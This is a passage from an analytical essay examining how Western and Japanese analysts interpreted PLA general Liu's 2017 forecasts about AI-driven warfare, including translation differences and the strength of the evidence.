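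The Chinese government warned other countries against this kind of competition in its 2025 submission to the United Nations. It said that states, especially major powers, should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or harm the legitimate security interests of others. It also called on them to avoid misjudgement and prevent an arms race.

Liu's message is in tension with that advice but does not strictly contradict it. The submission accepts that states will develop "legitimate" defence capabilities, and a country can overtake a rival without gaining an absolute advantage. The principle also suits a country that is behind, since the leader is closer to absolute advantage and has more to give up. China would find the principle harder to follow if the PLA did overtake the United States, because it would then have to limit its own advantage.

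## How Western analysts have read Liu

Elsa Kania quoted Liu in English as early as June 2017. That November, Kania published *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Liu's prediction heads the chapter on China's rise in AI. The report also uses a few sentences from this one general to support a claim about the whole PLA, that "at the highest levels" it appeared to recognise the shift to intelligentized war and meant to profit from it.

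### Liu as evidence of intent

Besides Liu, Kania cited Xi's calls for military innovation, the government's AI plan of July 2017 and an article by He Lei, then a vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. But Xi's remarks dated from August 2014 and concerned innovation in general, and the plan covered the whole economy, with defence as one use among many. Liu and He Lei addressed AI and war more directly, but neither had a seat on the CMC.

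Kania softened her claim about the PLA between June and November. In the June article, she wrote that the PLA "recognizes and seeks to capitalize on" the change in warfare and that it had a "unique opportunity". In the November report, she wrote that the PLA "appears to recognize and intend to capitalize" on the change and "may have" that opportunity. Her evidence from Liu was the same March statement both times.

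She put her main reservations in the footnotes, so anyone who quotes only the line at the head of the chapter misses them. She wrote that the PLA did not seem to have a formal AI strategy and that its technical officers probably saw the subject differently from its commanders. Her conversations with PLA academics suggested that they knew the idea of intelligentization but had no agreed theory of AI in war. In the main text she described a tendency toward "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI.

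The report also names Liu's commission as one of the bodies officially responsible for carrying out the July plan, along with the Equipment Development Department and the office that ran military-civil fusion. This makes Liu a better source, because by October he was talking about a programme that his own office had to help deliver.

Over the next few years Kania became more cautious in her claims about Chinese weapons but did not soften her view of China's aims. In June 2019 she testified on Chinese military innovation in AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Kania (2020) wrote in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that the systems China advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles. This steady improvement falls well short of the upheaval Liu expected.

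By 2021 she was nevertheless arguing that the PLA hoped to overtake the US military by seizing the initiative in a revolution in military affairs. She cited Liu's October statement, alongside remarks by Xi, as an example of this thinking. The October headline suits her argument better than the March statement because it is about China's chance to overtake, while most of what she had quoted from March is about war in general. She also acknowledged that some Chinese military writers were more sceptical and that people in the PLA probably still disagreed.

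### One phrase in several English versions

The English versions of 弯道超车, Liu's metaphor of overtaking on the bend, give different impressions of what he wanted.

Kania's June article left out the clause with Liu's driving metaphor and included only his warning about being disrupted, so he sounded mainly afraid of falling behind. In November she restored the clause as "change paradigms", which makes him sound like a theorist of innovation. That translation loses the image of a race against a rival in which China starts from behind. Kania explained the metaphor in a footnote, but anyone who repeats the sentence without the footnote omits Liu's claim about China's opportunity.

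For the October headline, Kania later used "turn sharply to surpass", which brings back the overtaking but changes the cause of the turn. In the Chinese image, the road bends for every driver, but a driver who "turns sharply" might be swerving by choice. The translation suggests a bold Chinese manoeuvre, whereas Liu's phrase suggests taking advantage of a change that is coming anyway. Kania seems to have been unsure of the wording, since she invited readers to propose a better one.

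"On the curve" is the most literal version. CSET used it in 2024, as did Lee (2023) in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, a study of Chinese military AI for the Defense AI Observatory at a German armed forces university in Hamburg. Both added an object that the headline lacks. CSET's "competitors" could be China's equals, whereas Lee's "more advanced militaries" explicitly places China behind. Liu didn't use Lee's words, but they are probably a fair reading, because a driver who is already in front has nobody to overtake.

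### Intent, budget or party language

Kania, CSET and Lee all take Liu at his word. CSET cites him as an example of the confidence in China's government and strategic community that AI could help the PLA catch up with or surpass the United States. It also describes him as "formerly of the Central Military Commission", which could mislead because he was never a member.

Liu may also have been bidding for money and attention. In 2017 he headed a commission little more than a year old, and according to Kania several of the main sources of research funding belonged to the Equipment Development Department and the armed services. A warning that the slow would be "disrupted" could have helped him persuade them to pay. Kania mentions the risk of competition and duplicated work among PLA bodies, and notes that informatization had produced inefficiency and corruption as well as advances. But neither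 she, CSET nor Lee suggests that Liu made his forecast to win funding or attention.

The setting gives some support to the view that Liu was seeking funds. Delegates use the annual legislative session to promote causes, as Lei Jun of Xiaomi did for AI the day before Liu spoke. But a general seeking funds would have had more effective private channels, and Liu could have both believed his forecast and wanted a larger budget. Only internal budget papers could establish whether the speech was a bid for money.

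Another suspicion is that Liu was repeating party language. This fits the October statement, made just after Xi's congress speech, better than the March one. But Kania later noted that the metaphor is common in PLA writing, so Liu's use of it is weak evidence of his personal views. None of the three analysts dismisses his remarks as a slogan.

Lee also cites a 2023 study by Mark Cozad and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that Chinese military authors still seem to be trying to convince the PLA's own officers to accept "systems warfare", in which each side tries to break the links between the other's sensors, commanders and weapons. If Liu was also writing for those officers, his urgent tone would be a sign of resistance inside the PLA, and Kania's reading, that the leadership had already seen the point, would be too simple. Cozad and colleagues were not writing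 about Liu, so this too is only a possible extension of their argument.

### High hopes and low marks

Lee uses the metaphor as a title, with a question mark added. The study contrasts Liu's optimism with much gloomier Chinese assessments of how the PLA compared with the American and even the Russian military. A 2018 Chinese paper, for example, found that the PLA lacked AI tools to process the information its surveillance systems were already collecting. Lee concludes that Chinese thinking about radical uses of AI was still largely theoretical. A shorter version of the study, from 2024, repeats the contrast.

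Liu's optimism is compatible with the Chinese military's gloom about its own abilities. He was describing an opportunity, and a military that rates itself poorly has the most reason to hope for one. But that poor rating does count against citing Liu as a sign that China was already close to taking the lead.

One piece of Lee's evidence is weak. In October 2022 the US government justified its chip controls by saying that China was using supercomputing and AI for faster military decisions, autonomous systems and weapons design. Lee takes this as further evidence that the PLA was only improving existing systems. But American officials wrote that list to justify a trade restriction and did not need to describe everything the PLA was doing.

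Lee's reference for the quotation is also puzzling. Lee attributes it to "the director" of the commission without naming Liu, and the footnote cites a defence ministry press conference of 26 November 2020. Liu was still director then, but the words closely match his headline of October 2017. A spokesperson may have repeated them, or Lee may have cited the press conference by mistake, since it also appears two notes earlier for a different point. Anyone relying on the footnote would date the remark three years late, to a time when intelligentization was already established official language.

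The most direct criticism of the early foreign writing comes from Japan. In *中国のAI 軍事革命（智能化戦争への挑戦）*, an article in the journal of CISTEC, a Japanese organisation concerned with security export controls, Yoshikazu Watanabe (渡部悦和, 2025) argued that the PLA had an overly optimistic picture of an AI revolution in warfare in 2018, and that Kania and other researchers, influenced by it, wrote in an elated mood. Watanabe had himself published an article on the subject in the same journal in May 2018, drawing mainly on Kania.

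Watanabe tested the optimism against a timetable in a paper that the Chinese authors Cai Mingchun and Lü Shoukun published in February 2017, a month before Liu spoke. The paper divided the move to intelligentized war into three stages. Until 2020 the PLA would mainly add AI to existing equipment and to systems that help commanders decide. By 2030 unmanned forces would carry out complex joint operations with a high degree of autonomy, and by 2045 AI would help manage the resources of the whole government. Watanabe judged that in early 2025 the PLA was still in the first stage, five years late, and would struggle to complete the second by 2030.

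The timetable in the journal articles is a stricter test than anything in the extracts from Liu, which contain no dates. But Liu never endorsed it, and it is not necessarily the PLA's plan. If the PLA missed it, that would show that some Chinese authors were too optimistic, but it would not refute Liu.

The charge of elation is only partly fair to Kania. In 2017 she listed China's shortage of AI specialists, its lag in chips and the PLA's lack of useful data, and described the PLA's work on AI as early "speculation and experimentation". But she was writing for American policymakers and didn't emphasize these weaknesses. Her summary urged the United States to fund research and prepare for the loss of its technological lead, and a Chinese general's promise of a revolution supported that case better than complaints about paperwork would have.

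In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Noon and Bassler say it is unclear whether China is close to a revolution in military affairs or "merely stumbling along" behind earlier American ideas. They argue that studying the PLA's efforts can spur the US military to prepare "regardless of China's actual progress". That may be good advice for a defence ministry, but it gives analysts little reason to check whether strategists like Liu were right.

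### How one translator's choices spread

Watanabe's 2018 article is the clearest case of a foreign reader depending on Kania, but there are others. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted the summary of Kania's 2017 report. Lee's bibliography lists six works that Kania wrote or co-wrote.

Relying on Kania in this way is normal in a small field, and her notes give the Chinese titles so that others can check the sources. But readers may mistake repetition for confirmation. Three authors who quote Liu from Kania are all relying on one source and one translation. Her phrase "military units' programming", probably a mistranslation, appears in both the June article and the November report, and an author who relied on either would have reported that Liu forecast changes in software.

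At least CSET and Lee did not copy her English, since neither uses "change paradigms" or "turn sharply to surpass". They may have worked from the Chinese or shared some other translation. Watanabe takes a more sober view and relies on CSET's 2024 study to describe Chinese experts' worries. So both the early enthusiasm and the later correction reached Japanese readers partly through American research.

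### What one official's remarks can prove

Kania opened another chapter of her 2017 report with a quotation from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven. He called it "hubris" to suggest that possible adversaries were less capable of deep innovation. Few readers would take that remark as proof of US doctrine or of what American forces could do. Liu's remarks should likewise not be taken as proof of Chinese doctrine or capability, but they are good evidence that a senior official wanted his audience to take AI seriously.

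Liu's statements are poor evidence of doctrine. Lee cites a better source, the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook that makes intelligentization a requirement for all the services. Lee also cites a 2021 survey of Chinese state media by Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan, who found that the PLA had not reached an official consensus on AI's basic attributes. In Lee's view, the PLA could not develop operational doctrine without that consensus, so Liu can hardly have been stating settled doctrine four years earlier.

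Liu was fairly representative of the PLA's scientists and military academics, several of whom were publishing similar views. It is much less clear that he spoke for the officers who would have to use the new systems in combat. If Kania was right that technical officers and commanders saw AI differently, Liu, a physicist who ran a technology commission, was probably among the more hopeful.

Contracts are a better guide to spending than Liu's forecast because they are commitments to buy something. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) describes how CSET researchers analyzed 343 PLA equipment contracts and identified seven areas of AI investment, including autonomous vehicles, predictive maintenance and automated target recognition. Stokes noted that the list is incomplete.

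Capability is the hardest thing to judge from outside. Kania described a command system that a team at the National University of Defense Technology had reportedly finished by December 2015 and supplied to some units, at least experimentally. This information came from Chinese press reports, which gave no details of what the software could do. Stokes noted that a drone's ability to fly without a crew reveals little about how far it can act on its own. He explained that AI for command and support is even harder to track because it is mostly software, so satellite images are less useful.

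In a report before its 2024 study, CSET called high-level strategic plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice" and noted that critics could dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". It recommended also reading what PLA officers and others write about AI. Such writing also helps in assessing a general's speeches, because specialists explaining a technical problem to one another have less reason to sound confident.

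Recent analysts do not always rely on Liu. Stokes, testifying to the same commission that had heard Kania in 2019, referred its members to her testimony for details of the PLA's research and experiments, but did not cite Liu. As evidence of China's intentions, he used Xi's speeches to the party congresses of 2017 and 2022, and the party's 2020 decision to pursue mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, with a goal for 2027. These sources carry more authority than the remarks of Liu, a commission director. Takagi, who asks whether the PLA expects too much of AI, also begins with a speech by Xi.

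Stokes was also less sure than Liu that a revolution would come. He expected mostly small, narrow improvements at first and accepted that some later changes could be revolutionary, but wrote of a revolution in military affairs "if it happens at all". AI has improved a great deal since February 2024, so change may come sooner than he expected. He also recommended that US intelligence put more resources into tracking which AI systems the PLA could actually develop and field.
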